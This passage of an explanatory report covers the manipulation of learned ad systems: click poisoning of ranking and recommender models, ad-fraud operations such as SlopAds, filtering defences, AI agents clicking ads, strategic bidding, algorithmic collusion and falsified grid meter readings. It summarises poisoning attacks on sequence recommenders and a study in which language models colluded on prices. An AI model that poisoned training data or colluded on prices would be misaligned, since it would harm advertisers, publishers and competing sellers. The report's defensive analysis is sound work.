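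The exact numbers would differ in a real CTR model, which uses many details about the visitor, the page and the advert, and shares evidence between similar adverts. But the difference between promotion and demotion should remain wherever a platform learns only from the adverts it shows.

### From rewriting clicks to supplying them

Research on data poisoning of models that learn from a continuous stream of data goes back at least to *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018). In 2023, two groups applied the idea to online learning to rank, in which a system shows an ordered list and uses the clicks to adjust the next list.

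*Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models* (Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who can read and rewrite the click record for a short period. The attacker reports a click whenever the target item appears and erases every click on other items. The attacker then stops, and in simulations the target stayed in first place almost all the time. Against one ranking algorithm, the attack has to last $16L\log T$ rounds, where $L$ is the number of items and $T$ the total number of rounds. With 50 items, that is about 11,000 rounds out of a million, or about 12,900 out of ten million, so the longer the system runs, the smaller the share of the record an attacker has to falsify.

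*Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks in which the amount of tampering needed also grows slowly, including one that works against any ranking algorithm that learns from clicks. The attacker again sees every list and can alter the clicks that follow. Few outsiders can do this, since even a click farm can add clicks but cannot erase other people's.

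Wang and colleagues also describe a more plausible route, in which a malicious browser extension changes the list on the visitor's screen. The visitor's click is real, but the platform credits it to an item the visitor never saw. A filter that only checks whether a human clicked would accept the click.

Many inputs to CTR models are categories, such as a city or a phone model, so an attacker's small numerical change may produce a value that does not exist. *Attacking Click-through Rate Predictors via Generating Realistic Fake Samples* (2024) solved this by replacing each impossible value with the nearest real one. Its black-box attack relied on a substitute model and produced fake samples that misled the target models. Developers could also use these samples to make a model more robust without losing accuracy.

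Later attacks need less access. In Chattopadhyay, Karamchandani and Moharir (2025), in *Observation-Free Attacks on Online Learning to Rank*, the attacker never sees anybody else's clicks. The targets are algorithms that give each item an index of roughly

$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{clicks}}{\text{times examined}} + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha\log t}{\text{times examined}}}$$

where $t$ is the number of rounds so far and $\alpha$ sets how much the system explores. The second term gives little-known items a chance. The attacker first withholds clicks from everything until both terms are small for every item, then clicks only on the targets. The other items now have such low indexes that the system almost never shows them again, so it does not find out that people like them.

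In tests with ten films, three places in the list and 500,000 rounds, the two versions of the attack had to manipulate 11,265 and 12,811 rounds, both under 3% of the total. By the paper's formulas, the first version makes no clicks in about nine-tenths of its rounds, so a defence that inspects only clicks would miss most of it. But the attack starts when learning starts, and the attacker supplies all the feedback in the manipulated rounds. On a large platform, that might be possible for a new category of adverts with little traffic, but hardly anywhere else.

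Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IndirectAD*, attacked recommender systems with fake accounts equal to 0.05% of the users, or 500 accounts on a platform with a million. Earlier attacks typically needed at least 1%. To promote a target item indirectly, the fake accounts promote a "trigger" item that the intended audience is already inclined to like and also interact with the target, so the model learns to associate the two. The effect was small. In one test on Amazon book data, the target reached the top 20 recommendations of 0.38% of users, or 1.14% with twice as many fake accounts, while the closest earlier attack reached nobody. The attacker needs access to part of the training data, and Mao and colleagues did not test the attack against a platform's defences against fake accounts.

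*AlignPoison* (2026) applies the trigger idea to recommenders that generate the next item from a user's history, much as a language model generates the next word. It estimates the value of sending $n$ fake histories to imitate a particular context $Q$ as

$$J(Q,n)=\mu(H_Q)\,A_Q(n)$$

where $\mu(H_Q)$ is how often real users reach that context and $A_Q(n)$ is the chance that the attack then works. The attacker estimates both by querying the recommender, then spends a fixed budget on the most promising contexts. Everywhere else, the recommendations can look normal.

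These are all laboratory results, and most concern films, books or search results rather than adverts. They show that learning from clicks has exploitable weaknesses, but they provide less evidence of how often anyone exploits them in an ad auction. Most of the fraud that investigators find is committed for money.

### SlopAds

HUMAN Security, a company that sells protection against advertising fraud, exposed one such operation in September 2025. Abel, Kaye and colleagues (2025), in *Satori Threat Intelligence Alert*, describe how SlopAds used 224 Android apps, which people had downloaded more than 38 million times from Google Play. It worked in this order:

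1. The app checked how it had arrived on the phone. If the owner had found it in the store, it behaved as advertised. If the owner had come through one of the fraudsters' own adverts, it continued.
2. It downloaded four image files with pieces of a program hidden inside them and assembled the program on the phone.
3. It looked for debugging tools, emulators and other signs that a researcher was watching.
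4. It opened invisible browser windows and loaded game and news sites that the fraudsters owned. Redirects along the way disguised where the traffic came from.
5. Code in the hidden windows clicked on adverts, with instructions on where and when to click.

At its peak, the operation produced 2.3 billion bid requests a day. Its first check would hide the fraud from a reviewer who simply installed the app from the store. The traffic came from real phones, so checks for data-centre addresses or fake devices would not have helped much. HUMAN found the operation through unusual patterns in its traffic data, which led to a group of promotional websites and then to more than 300 related domains. Google removed the apps.

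Any CTR model trained on these clicks would have learned that visitors to certain game sites were unusually likely to click on ads, and bidding software that relied on it might have paid more for ad space on those sites.

A similar operation, Trapdoor, appeared within months. HUMAN Security's *HUMAN's Satori Researchers Identify and Disrupt Multi-Layered Ad Fraud and Malvertising Scheme* (2026) reports that it used 455 apps with 24 million downloads and, like the earlier operation, checked how the app was installed. It reached 480 million bid requests a day.

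### Filtering before and after the bill

A platform can reject suspect traffic before anyone bids on it, after the click but before billing, or after the advertiser has paid. Sharma (2026) describes Google's approach to the last two stages in *We’re introducing a new transparency tool for invalid traffic in Google Ads*, a post from November 12. Sharma states that Google does not charge for invalid traffic, uses several layers of defence to catch it before billing, and issues credits for what it detects later "where appropriate and possible". A new overview card shows advertisers both amounts. Sharma also reports that Google has reduced advertisers' exposure to invalid leads (false enquiries from supposed customers) by an average of 30% in 2026.

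A year earlier, *How we're using AI in new ways to fight invalid traffic* (Bjorke, 2025) reported that language models reviewing apps, web pages and ad placements had helped cut invalid traffic from deceptive or disruptive ad serving by 40%. Both percentages come from Google and neither has a published baseline, so they show the direction of change but not how much fraud remains.

A late credit for invalid clicks corrects the bill but may leave those clicks in the advertiser's data. According to Google's *About invalid traffic*, the company freezes campaign metrics at the end of each month, so a later credit does not change the clicks in the ordinary campaign report. An advertiser that trains its own bidding model on those reports would therefore still be training it on credited clicks. It should use the separate credit report, which distinguishes activity that Google filtered before the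 invoice from activity it credited afterwards. Google's posts describe billing and reporting, but do not explain whether credited clicks still influence its own models.

Filters commonly check whether the internet address belongs to a data centre, whether the browser's details are consistent, and whether the timing of clicks looks human. Each check has known workarounds. SlopAds, for example, used real phones. In July 2026, HUMAN Security (2026) described NewsJunkie, in which sellers disguised worthless traffic as premium programmes on internet-connected televisions and each sent up to nearly two billion bid requests a day. Even easily detected bots can get through if nobody checks for them. Adalytics, an advertising research company, found adverts reaching bots that openly identified themselves and ran in Google's data centres.

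Stricter filtering also removes honest traffic. *Uncertainty Modeling for Multi-Objective RTA Interception with Distillation Acceleration* (2025) reports a seven-day live test of a system that blocks suspect requests before the advertiser bids. Relative to ordinary operation, the share of fraudulent clicks fell by 3.59%, total clicks by 3.78%, and the number of users who converted (for example, by buying something) by 0.72%. The paper treats this loss of converted users as an acceptable tradeoff for better traffic.

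If the fraud rate is the share of clicks that are fraudulent, the number of fraudulent clicks fell by about 7.2%. The lost clicks were therefore about 1.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as the average click. Most of them were still legitimate, unless more than a quarter of all clicks were originally fraudulent. Few of them would have led to a conversion, so the advertiser may not mind losing them, but a publisher who earned money from them might.

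### Deciding what the model may learn from

A platform has to make billing decisions quickly, but it can often delay training. It can therefore keep suspect events out of the training data even when it is not sure enough to refuse payment.

The simplest way is to quarantine doubtful events. The platform accepts events that look clean, rejects the obvious fakes, and holds the rest until more evidence arrives, such as a purchase, a complaint or the discovery that a thousand other phones behaved identically. In the example, 17 of 170 fake clicks survive the first filter. If two days in quarantine expose half of those, B's owner needs 340 fake clicks to get 17 through. The drawback is that the model learns about new adverts two days late, which matters for a one-day sale. Some verdicts also take longer than any practical quarantine, as Google's credits after the invoice show. The platform therefore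 needs to record which events went into each version of the model, so that it can remove the bad ones and retrain from an earlier version.

Quarantine can also create false labels. Suppose the filter holds back 21 of A's 200 clicks because many of A's customers use privacy software that hides their location. If the platform removes those clicks but leaves the views, A appears to have 179 clicks in 10,000 views. Its score falls to $17.90 and B wins, even without an attack. A competitor could cause the same error by sending A about 1,112 crude fake clicks that the filter is sure to catch. To prevent this, the platform should remove each suspect click together with its view.

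Another measure is to limit how much any one source can influence the estimate. If source $s$ supplies $n_s$ views and $c_s$ clicks, the platform can use

$$\widehat{\text{CTR}}=\frac{\sum_s w_s c_s}{\sum_s w_s n_s},\qquad w_s=\min\!\left(1,\frac{m}{n_s}\right)$$

so that no source counts for more than $m$ views. With $m = 1$, 17 clicks from one phone count as one, and B stays behind. Seventeen clicks from 17 phones still put B ahead. SlopAds had millions of phones, and its peak traffic averages out at only about 60 bid requests a day per download, although the phones that took part must have sent more. The platform also has to choose what counts as a source. Thousands of honest people may share one mobile network address, and one fraudster may control thousands of accounts. A limit per publisher or per app would have restricted SlopAds more than a limit per phone, but it also holds back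 large honest publishers.

Limits on influence have a further weakness when many computers train a ranking model together. *Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems* (2026) tests a defence called RankGuard against several kinds of poisoning. In the simplest, malicious participants click on irrelevant results and ignore relevant ones. In another, they send updates of ordinary size that point in the opposite direction from the honest ones, which gets past defences that look for statistical outliers. The paper also tests an attacker who tailors the poisoning to RankGuard, which is the right test for any defence that fraudsters will eventually learn about.

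The last opportunity to catch bad data is just before a retrained model goes into service. Useful checks are:

- Compare the new batch with earlier ones for each advert, publisher and network, counting views as well as clicks. A sudden crowd of visitors who never click deserves the same attention as a burst of clicks.
- Retrain without each of the largest sources in turn. If leaving out one publisher changes the winners of many auctions, hold its data for review.
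- Test the new model on views for which the platform chose the advert at random, from accounts with a long history. Random choice costs some income, but it also gives adverts like A a way back.
- Replay recent auctions with the old and new models, and look at which adverts have started or stopped winning.
- As with a vendor's update, start with a small share of traffic and keep the old model ready.

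Replaying auctions is the most useful of these methods for detecting the attack on A. Seventeen clicks would hardly change the model's average error across millions of views, but the replay would show B taking A's place. The most common mistake is probably testing the model on a random part of the same log it was trained on. If the log contains fake clicks, a model that has learned to predict them scores better than one that has not.

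An attacker can still get through by changing the data slightly in each batch, as Kravchik and colleagues did when they poisoned industrial detectors. Comparing each batch with one from several months earlier makes this harder, but some differences will come from changes in taste or season. *AlignPoison* is hard to detect because its effect appears only after certain items in a user's history. Checking each advert's average position would miss it, and nobody can check every possible history. The practical compromise is to examine the contexts in which an advert's position has changed most.

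### When an AI agent clicks for a person

An AI agent that compares flights for its user generates automated traffic, but a real person wants the flight. Advertisers can therefore no longer judge whether a click is worth paying for by the usual check of whether a human made it.

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested whether websites can recognise AI agents. Seven agents, including ChatGPT Agent and Claude for Chrome, and 56 students booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum on a test website. A classifier that used only browser details, such as screen size and installed fonts, reached an F1 score of about 0.82, while one that used behaviour reached 0.999. Some agents pasted text instead of typing it, others typed with only a few milliseconds between keys, and all of them scrolled in jumps. Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught one of the seven agents, while the researchers'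 classifier caught them all.

The near-perfect score probably overstates what an advertising platform could achieve. None of the agents was trying to pass as human, and typing, which was among the best clues, isn't involved in clicking on an advert. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria expect that later agents may behave more like people. Agents can identify themselves with cryptographic signatures, but this is voluntary, and a signature identifies the software that sent the request without proving that a person wanted the result.

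Treating every agent as invalid can also cost publishers advertising revenue. Digiday's *When bots look like buyers*, published soon after OpenAI released its Atlas browser, reports that an advertiser stopped all its spending with the publisher Salon after a measurement company flagged a rise in invalid traffic from AI agents. Salon still had plenty of human readers. The two large measurement companies in the article, DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, counted agents as general invalid traffic, the category for ordinary bots and crawlers.

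The rules are still unsettled. The Media Rating Council, which audits measurement companies in the United States, lists agents with a human involved as a grey area in its *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026). It plans to issue new standards in stages until early 2027. In the meantime, it suggests that buyers ask measurement companies what data they train their models on, how they vet it, and how often they retrain.

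Even a welcome click from an AI agent is a bad training label for a model of human behaviour. Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025), in *Machine-Readable Ads*, ran 300 trials in which agents encountered adverts while doing ten everyday tasks. The agents ignored purely visual appeals and clicked on banners only when the banners came with buttons or labels in machine-readable text. *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?* (2025) cites an experiment in which agents with no good way of recognising adverts clicked on 86% of deceptive pop-ups. Those experiments used older models, so today's agents may behave differently, but there is no reason to expect them to respond to images as people do.

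A platform can avoid part of the problem by deciding separately whether to bill for a click and whether to train on it. For example, it might charge for an agent's click that ends in a purchase, but use that click to train a separate model for agents instead of the model that predicts human clicks. This works only for agents the platform can recognise. It also gives fraudsters a reason to present their bots as somebody's assistant, so the platform should require a completed purchase, or something equally hard to fake, before it pays.

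### Why loss totals disagree

Most published totals come from companies that sell fraud detection. Fraudlogix's *The State Of Ad Fraud 2026* found that 20.64% of 105.7 billion advert views were invalid and described about $37 billion of U.S. spending as "at risk". fraud0's *Google Ads invalid-activity credits vs refunds* gives a similar rate for 2025, 21.3%, but for website visits, excluding search engines' crawlers. The two figures don't confirm each other because they count different things.

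Fraudlogix's dollar figure corresponds to applying its rate to about $179 billion of spending. That would equal the loss only if invalid views cost as much as valid ones, the sample represented the whole market, and nobody filtered the traffic or gave refunds. "At risk" is therefore a fair description, but readers may easily take it to mean "stolen".

The Media Rating Council's *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025) explains that the council avoids the word "fraud" because it implies an intention that measurement cannot always establish. Invalid traffic includes non-fraudulent visits by search crawlers as well as fraudulent traffic from phones running SlopAds apps.

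Differences in units also make counts of fake traffic hard to compare. Digiday reports that DoubleVerify counted more than two billion ad requests a month from general invalid traffic in late 2024. HUMAN counted more than that from SlopAds in a single day. The companies watch different parts of the market, count different kinds of traffic, and may count one advertising space several times if it is offered to several buyers. Most bid requests never lead to a sale, and HUMAN could not estimate what SlopAds had cost advertisers, according to Digiday.

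Detection companies benefit from high fraud totals and platforms from low ones, so an advertiser deciding how much to spend on protection will learn more from its own records. For each publisher, it can compare the clicks it paid for, the clicks the platform later credited and the purchases that followed, then look first at publishers that send many clicks but almost no customers.

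## Making learned auctions and prices harder to manipulate

Advertisers can also mislead a platform without faking clicks. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid or the reserve price (the lowest price the seller will accept), whichever is higher. A bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so in a single auction it can do no better than bid what the advert is worth to it. This changes when the seller uses past bids to set later reserve prices. *Revenue-Incentive Tradeoffs in Dynamic Reserve Pricing* (2021) notes that an advertiser may then shade its bids (bid below its true value) to get lower reserve prices in future.

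The problem is worst when a bidder has no rivals. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed observe in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2013) that precise targeting leaves many ad auctions with only one bidder, who in effect accepts or refuses the reserve price.

### A ten-round example

Suppose a seller offers a buyer ten items, one at a time, each worth $1 to the buyer. The first price is $0.50. If the buyer accepts, the seller decides it asked too little and charges $0.90 for each of the other nine. If the buyer refuses, the seller charges $0.30 for each of them.

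| First answer | Buyer's gain | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | $0.50 + 9 × $0.10 = $1.40 | $0.50 + 9 × $0.90 = $8.60 |
| Refuse | 9 × $0.70 = $6.30 | 9 × $0.30 = $2.70 |

Refusing costs the buyer $0.50 at once and saves it $5.40 later.

An impatient buyer would accept instead. If it discounts each later round by a factor of 0.4, a dollar gained in the second round is worth 40 cents to it now, and a dollar gained in the third is worth 16 cents. The nine later rounds together count for about 0.67 of a current round. Accepting is then worth $0.50 + 0.67 × $0.10, or about $0.57, and refusing is worth 0.67 × $0.70, or about $0.47. Refusing is the better choice again once the factor rises above about 0.45.

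The seller can also make refusing more expensive. For example, it could keep the price at $0.50 for six rounds, then raise it to $0.90 if the buyer has bought even once. A perfectly patient buyer now gains $3.40 by accepting throughout and $2.80 by refusing in all six rounds, so it accepts. The seller earns $6.60 instead of $2.70, but it spends six of the ten rounds learning a price that it can use in only four.

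### Why patient buyers are a problem

Amin and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They define strategic regret as the revenue a seller loses compared with charging a truthful buyer the best fixed price in every round. The result depends on the buyer's horizon,

$$T_\gamma = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds and $\gamma$ the discount factor. For any pricing algorithm, there is some buyer against whom the seller loses at least $T_\gamma/12$, counting the highest possible value of an item as 1. A buyer who does not discount has $T_\gamma = T$, so the loss grows in step with the number of rounds and the seller never learns its way out of it.

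A seller can do well against impatient buyers. In Amin and colleagues' method for a buyer whose value never changes, the seller starts at the highest price and cuts it by a small fixed percentage after each refusal. If the buyer's value is 1, the seller loses at most about $4T_\gamma\sqrt{T}$. Over a million rounds, this bound is under 1% of the possible revenue when $\gamma = 0.4$, but at $\gamma = 0.996$ it equals all of the possible revenue, so it guarantees the seller nothing.

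Amin and colleagues argue that advertisers are impatient in practice, since an advert for a film is almost worthless long after the release. This is convincing over weeks, but less so from one auction to the next. A discount factor of 0.996 per round means that the buyer cares half as much about an auction 173 rounds away, and an advertiser in several thousand auctions a day reaches that round within about an hour. Most advertisers are surely more patient than that. The theory therefore mainly helps sellers who change prices slowly enough for the buyer's impatience to matter.

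### Setting one bidder's reserve from the others' bids

When several bidders compete, the seller can also limit manipulation by learning about each bidder from the others. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2020), in *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions*, first measure the damage from manipulation when all bidders face the same learned reserve. In their example, two bidders each draw a new value between 0 and 1 for every item, with all values equally likely, and the seller picks the reserve that would have earned the most on past bids.

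One bidder then shades. Whenever its value lies between 0.378 and 0.667, it bids 0.378, and otherwise it bids truthfully. The learned reserve falls from 0.5 to 0.378:

| Reserve price | Seller's revenue per item | Shading bidder's gain per item |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | No reason to shade |
| Learned, both bidders truthful | 0.417 | 0.083 |
| Learned, one bidder shading | 0.383 | 0.109 |

The bidder who shades its bids gains over 30%, and the seller loses more than 40% of the revenue the reserve price had added. With only one bidder, shading drives revenue towards zero.

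Kanoria and Nazerzadeh's remedy has two rules. First, the seller sets each bidder's reserve price using only the other bidders' past bids, so a bidder can no longer lower its own reserve by shading its bids. Second, only the highest bidder can win, and if it bids below its reserve, the item goes unsold.

The second rule helps prevent manipulation, though it looks wasteful. Without it, the seller would remove every bidder who bids below their own reserve and sell to the highest remaining bidder. A bidder could then bid 1 whenever its value is above 0.5, which would raise its rival's reserve to 1 and exclude the rival. In the two-bidder example, this increases the cheating bidder's gain by 50%.

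With both rules in place, truthful bidding is an equilibrium even for bidders who don't discount the future. Revenue approaches that of the best fixed reserve, and Kanoria and Nazerzadeh expect a few thousand past auctions to be enough. This result is consistent with the theorem about patient buyers, which concerns a buyer with no competitors.

The guarantee requires bidders to be fairly similar. If a luxury brand values a view at $10 and its rivals value it at $1, the brand gets a reserve meant for the rivals, and the rivals get a reserve they can never meet. The loss grows with the square of the difference, so small differences cause little loss. The guarantee also covers only bidders who act alone. Two advertisers can lower each other's reserves by agreeing to shade their bids, and one advertiser with two accounts can do the same.

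### Learning from outcomes, slowly and in secret

Ad views differ by page, time and visitor, so a seller usually wants a reserve price that depends on these details. *Dynamic Incentive-aware Learning* (Golrezaei, Javanmard and Mirrokni, 2020) models each bidder's value as a weighted sum of such details plus random noise, and the seller has to learn the weights.

The method ignores the size of the bids and learns only from who won. If an item is worth $1.00 to a bidder and a bid of $0.60 would win, bidding $0.80 gives the seller the same information as bidding $1.00. The bidder can bring prices down only by losing auctions it wanted to win. The seller also updates its estimates only between episodes, each twice as long as the last, so the bidder has to wait longer and longer to benefit from losing.

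Delay works only on bidders who discount. If the seller knows how the noise is distributed, the part of its loss that comes from strategic bidding grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\log^2 T}{\log^2(1/\gamma)}$$

which rises very slowly with the number of rounds but very fast with patience. Going from $\gamma = 0.4$ to $\gamma = 0.99$ multiplies it by more than 8,000. When the noise distribution is unknown and changes over time, the seller has to experiment more. The total loss then grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$, and Golrezaei and colleagues measure it against a less demanding standard.

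Huh and Kandasamy (2025), in *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing*, add secrecy. The seller learns only from rounds that it picks at random and does not reveal, and in a small share of rounds, $\varepsilon$, it charges a random price. Buyers bid before they see the price. A buyer who values an item at $v$ but bids $b$ therefore sometimes misses a purchase it wanted, at an average cost of about

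$$\varepsilon\int_b^v (v-p)\,dp = \frac{\varepsilon\,(v-b)^2}{2}$$

per round. With $\varepsilon = 5\%$, bidding $0.70 for an item worth $1.00 costs about a fifth of a cent. That is very little, but if the seller learns from only one round in a thousand, each shaded bid has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of lowering later prices. The lower prices would have to be worth about $2.25 to make the lie pay.

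The guarantee holds at every equilibrium among the buyers, whereas many earlier results cover only one buyer or a favourable equilibrium. It still requires buyers to discount future gains. The running time can grow as the number of rounds raised to a power of order $1/\varepsilon^2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ that power is around 100, which makes the full method impractical for an ad exchange. A platform could still add random sampling and occasional random prices to its existing pricing model, but the proof would not cover that use.

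A simpler precaution is to leave the highest bid of each auction out of the data, as researchers did in a field experiment at Yahoo that Kanoria and Nazerzadeh describe. Sellers also pool many kinds of advertising space so that no single bidder has much influence on the estimate. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Empirical Revenue Maximization Algorithm with Endogenous Sampling* supports this by proving that a given number of altered bids moves the learned price less as the sample grows. But pooling leaves the seller with one reserve price for spaces of very different value.

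### When the seller exploits the bidder's software

Bidders also use learning algorithms, and a seller who knows how these work can exploit them. Many are no-regret algorithms, which over time do about as well as the best single bid would have done. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) shows that this guarantee protects bidders less than it appears to. Common versions are "mean-based", meaning they nearly always choose the option with the best record so far.

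Take 1,200 rounds with one buyer, whose value is $0.25 in half the rounds, $0.50 in a quarter and $1 in a quarter. The buyer's software keeps a separate record for each value. The best fixed price earns the seller $300. Instead, the seller gives the item away to anyone who bids $1 for the first 600 rounds, then starts charging that $1:

| Rounds | Price | Values at which the software buys | Revenue |
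|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 600 | $0 | All | $0 |
| 601 to 800 | $1 | All | $200 |
| 801 to 1,200 | $1 | $0.50 and $1 | $200 |

When the item is worth $0.25, the software gained $0.25 a round while the item was free and now loses $0.75 a round, so its total gain from bidding $1 stays positive for another 200 rounds. When the item is worth $0.50, the gain and loss per round are equal, and the software keeps overpaying until the end. The seller earns $400. With a more elaborate set of offers, the seller could take nearly all of the $600 that the items are worth to the buyer.

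Any advertiser can stop this scheme by adding a rule that the software must never bid above its value. The seller can still earn $350 in the same example by starting with a high reserve and lowering it. Braverman and colleagues build a learner that also checks whether it would have done better by acting as if its value were lower. At a value of $0.50, it would find that the $0.25 policy had already stopped buying. Against this learner, the seller can do no better in the long run than charge the best fixed price.

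*From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026) shows that any no-regret algorithm can have this protection if it learns what share of views should get each bid, rather than a bid for each value. The software ranks views by value and might, for example, bid nothing on the lowest 40%, $0.50 on the next 35% and $1 on the rest. Zhao proves that the seller's revenue can then exceed that of some truthful auction by at most the bidders' total regret. Because regret per round shrinks towards zero, the seller's average revenue cannot exceed that of the best truthful auction in the long run.

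The proof holds even if the seller changes the auction's rules every round, as long as a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning and a bid of zero costs nothing. It assumes that all bidders use the method, that their values are independent, and that they see the bids and the rules after each round. Real exchanges seldom reveal all of this. But the idea is easy to adopt, and an advertiser can at least ask a bidding-software vendor how its product responds to a run of free wins followed by high prices.

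### Goals and budgets can be false too

Advertisers can also misstate the goals and budgets they give their auto-bidding software. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (2023) proves that a second-price auction, which makes honest bidding optimal in a single round, does not make it optimal to report budgets or target costs honestly.

A simplified example shows how a false target can pay. Advertisers A and R compete for 100 clicks a day, with a reserve of $0.10. R's software bids $1 until its $40 budget runs out. A is willing to pay up to $0.40 a click, and its software bids whatever target A states:

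| A's stated target | R's clicks | A's clicks | Platform's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.40 (true) | 100 at $0.40 | 0 | $40 |
| $0.80 (false) | 50 at $0.80 | 50 at $0.10 | $45 |

A's exaggeration doubles R's price and uses up R's budget by midday. A then buys the rest of the day's clicks at the reserve price. The platform earns $5 more, and R loses half its clicks, even though A did nothing fraudulent to the auction's mechanics.

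The trick is risky for A when R's software spreads its spending over the day, as many auto-bidders do. R might cut its bid to $0.60, and A would then pay $0.60 for clicks it did not want at that price. Spreading out spending is therefore a partial defence. A platform can also look for advertisers who consistently pay far less than their stated target while a rival runs out of money. Some of them will just be lucky, so the platform can replay the auctions with a different target to see who gains.

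*Incentive Mechanism Design for ROI-constrained Auto-bidding* (2020) argues that the bidding software and the auction rules should be designed together, because advertisers have no reason to state their true demands unless doing so helps them. It helps the platform that, as *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) points out, an advertiser can check afterwards whether the software met the stated goal, which is much easier than working out what other bids would have achieved.

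### Bidders that settle on low prices

Learning bidders can also hold prices down together without anyone planning it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had two simple Q-learning programs bid a million times for an item worth 1 to both, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. The programs used the same basic method as the learned voltage controller, but their only record of past auctions was a running score for each possible bid.

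In second-price auctions, the programs ended up bidding close to 1. In first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, the average bid settled at 0.24.

This happens because each program updates only the score of the bid it has just used. Suppose both bid 0.30 and share the wins. If one tries 0.40, it wins every time, so the other soon moves up as well. Both now earn less than they did at 0.30, but their old scores for 0.30 are still high, so they soon drift back. In a first-price auction, the winner also gains by lowering its bid until it only just beats its rival, which makes low bids easier to find again. This doesn't apply in a second-price auction, where the winner's own bid doesn't affect what it pays.

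Telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won restores competition. Each program can then calculate what every other bid would have earned, so it lowers its estimate of what 0.30 earns when that bid would have lost to 0.40. Google began giving buyers this figure in 2019, when it moved its Ad Manager auctions to the first-price format. Sharing the figure costs the seller nothing directly, but it also reveals information about rivals, which would help an advertiser like A judge how to drain R's budget.

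It is uncertain how much of this happens in real markets. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023), a response to the experiment, stresses that the evidence comes from specific implementations of identical Q-learning bidders. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that companies commonly use Q-learning to set prices, and cites work in which the collusion disappears when the programs experiment enough. Banchio and Skrzypacz found low bids even when experimentation never stopped, so the amount of experimentation probably matters. The closest field evidence they cite comes from petrol stations, whose margins rose after they adopted automated pricing.

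*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) found behaviour similar to Q-learning's when commercial language models set prices for competing sellers. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) proves that even no-regret algorithms can reach collusive prices, but identifies a broad class of algorithms that can't. These algorithms learn to avoid any action that has almost always done worse than some alternative. In a standard model of two competing sellers, they end up close to the competitive price. The proof doesn't apply to Q-learning because Q-learning looks ahead, and can choose an action with a worse immediate result to avoid a price war later.

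The proof does not apply to the first-price experiment. It rules out an action only if some alternative does strictly better whatever the rival does, then repeats this test on the actions that remain. In the auction, bids of 0.20 and 0.25 both earn nothing against a rival who bids 0.50, so the first round of the test rules out no bids.

A buyer of bidding software should therefore check separately whether a seller can exploit it and whether it competes properly with other software. Sellers can exploit mean-based learners, but these learners compete properly in Nisan and Zerah's pricing model. Learners that minimise "swap regret" do well on both counts, though the proofs concern different markets and somewhat different versions of swap regret. This is a stricter test of whether a learner would have done better by replacing one action with another throughout.

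### Strategy, collusion and attack

An operator needs to know which kind of conduct it is facing, because the right response differs.

| Conduct | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Refusing $0.50 to get a lower price later | Change the pricing rules |
| Collusion | Two advertisers agree to keep their bids low | Keep the records and involve lawyers or the competition authority |
| Attack | Using a stolen account, faking clicks, falsifying a meter | Block it, reverse the payments, investigate |

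Refusing a price is ordinary bargaining, and a platform that treats it as fraud will punish honest customers who found the price too high. Reporting a false cost target is harder to classify, because much depends on what the contract requires the advertiser to disclose.

Software that settles on low bids by itself fits none of the rows well. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) explains that legal doctrine on collusion relies heavily on overt communication between competitors. Two Q-learning programs that settle on low bids do so without exchanging messages. The paper describes proposals to test for collusion statistically, using only data collected while the software is in use.

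Low bids alone are weak evidence of cooperation, because the advertisers may not value the space. It is more suspicious when a bidder repeatedly passes up profit. If two bidders who value an item at $1 both bid $0.25 and share the wins, each earns about $0.375 per auction. Either could earn $0.70 by bidding $0.30, as long as the other didn't change its bid. An auditor who finds that bidders missed such profits for months has evidence of either poor software or some form of cooperation, and needs the software's design records to tell which. The auditor also needs to know roughly what the item was worth to each bidder, which advertisers may not want to reveal.

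### False measurements and electricity prices

In electricity markets, prices depend on measurements as well as bids. Many wholesale markets set a separate price at each point on the grid. When a line is full, no more cheap power can get through, and the price on the far side rises. *False Data Injection Attacks in Electricity Markets* (Xie, Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) showed that a trader who can falsify the readings behind those prices could profit.

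Suppose a power line from west to east is at its limit of 100 megawatts. One more megawatt-hour costs $30 in the west and $50 in the east, where a more expensive plant has to supply it. The day before, a trader who owns no power plant sold 100 megawatt-hours in the east at $50 each, and now has to buy them back at the real-time price. If that price is also $50, the trader breaks even.

The trader then alters several meter readings in matching proportions, so that they pass the grid's consistency check and the line appears to carry 97 megawatts. Because the line appears to have room for more cheap western power, the pricing software sets the eastern price at $30. The trader makes $20 on each megawatt-hour, or $2,000 in an hour. The line is still full, and the eastern plant may receive $30 for power that costs it $50 to produce.

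The 3% error cut the price by 40% because it moved the line's measured flow across a threshold. The same false reading on a line carrying 70 megawatts would not have changed any price. The meters to protect first are therefore those used to determine the flow on lines that are often near their limits. There are far fewer of these than the meters that would need protection to rule out every undetectable attack.

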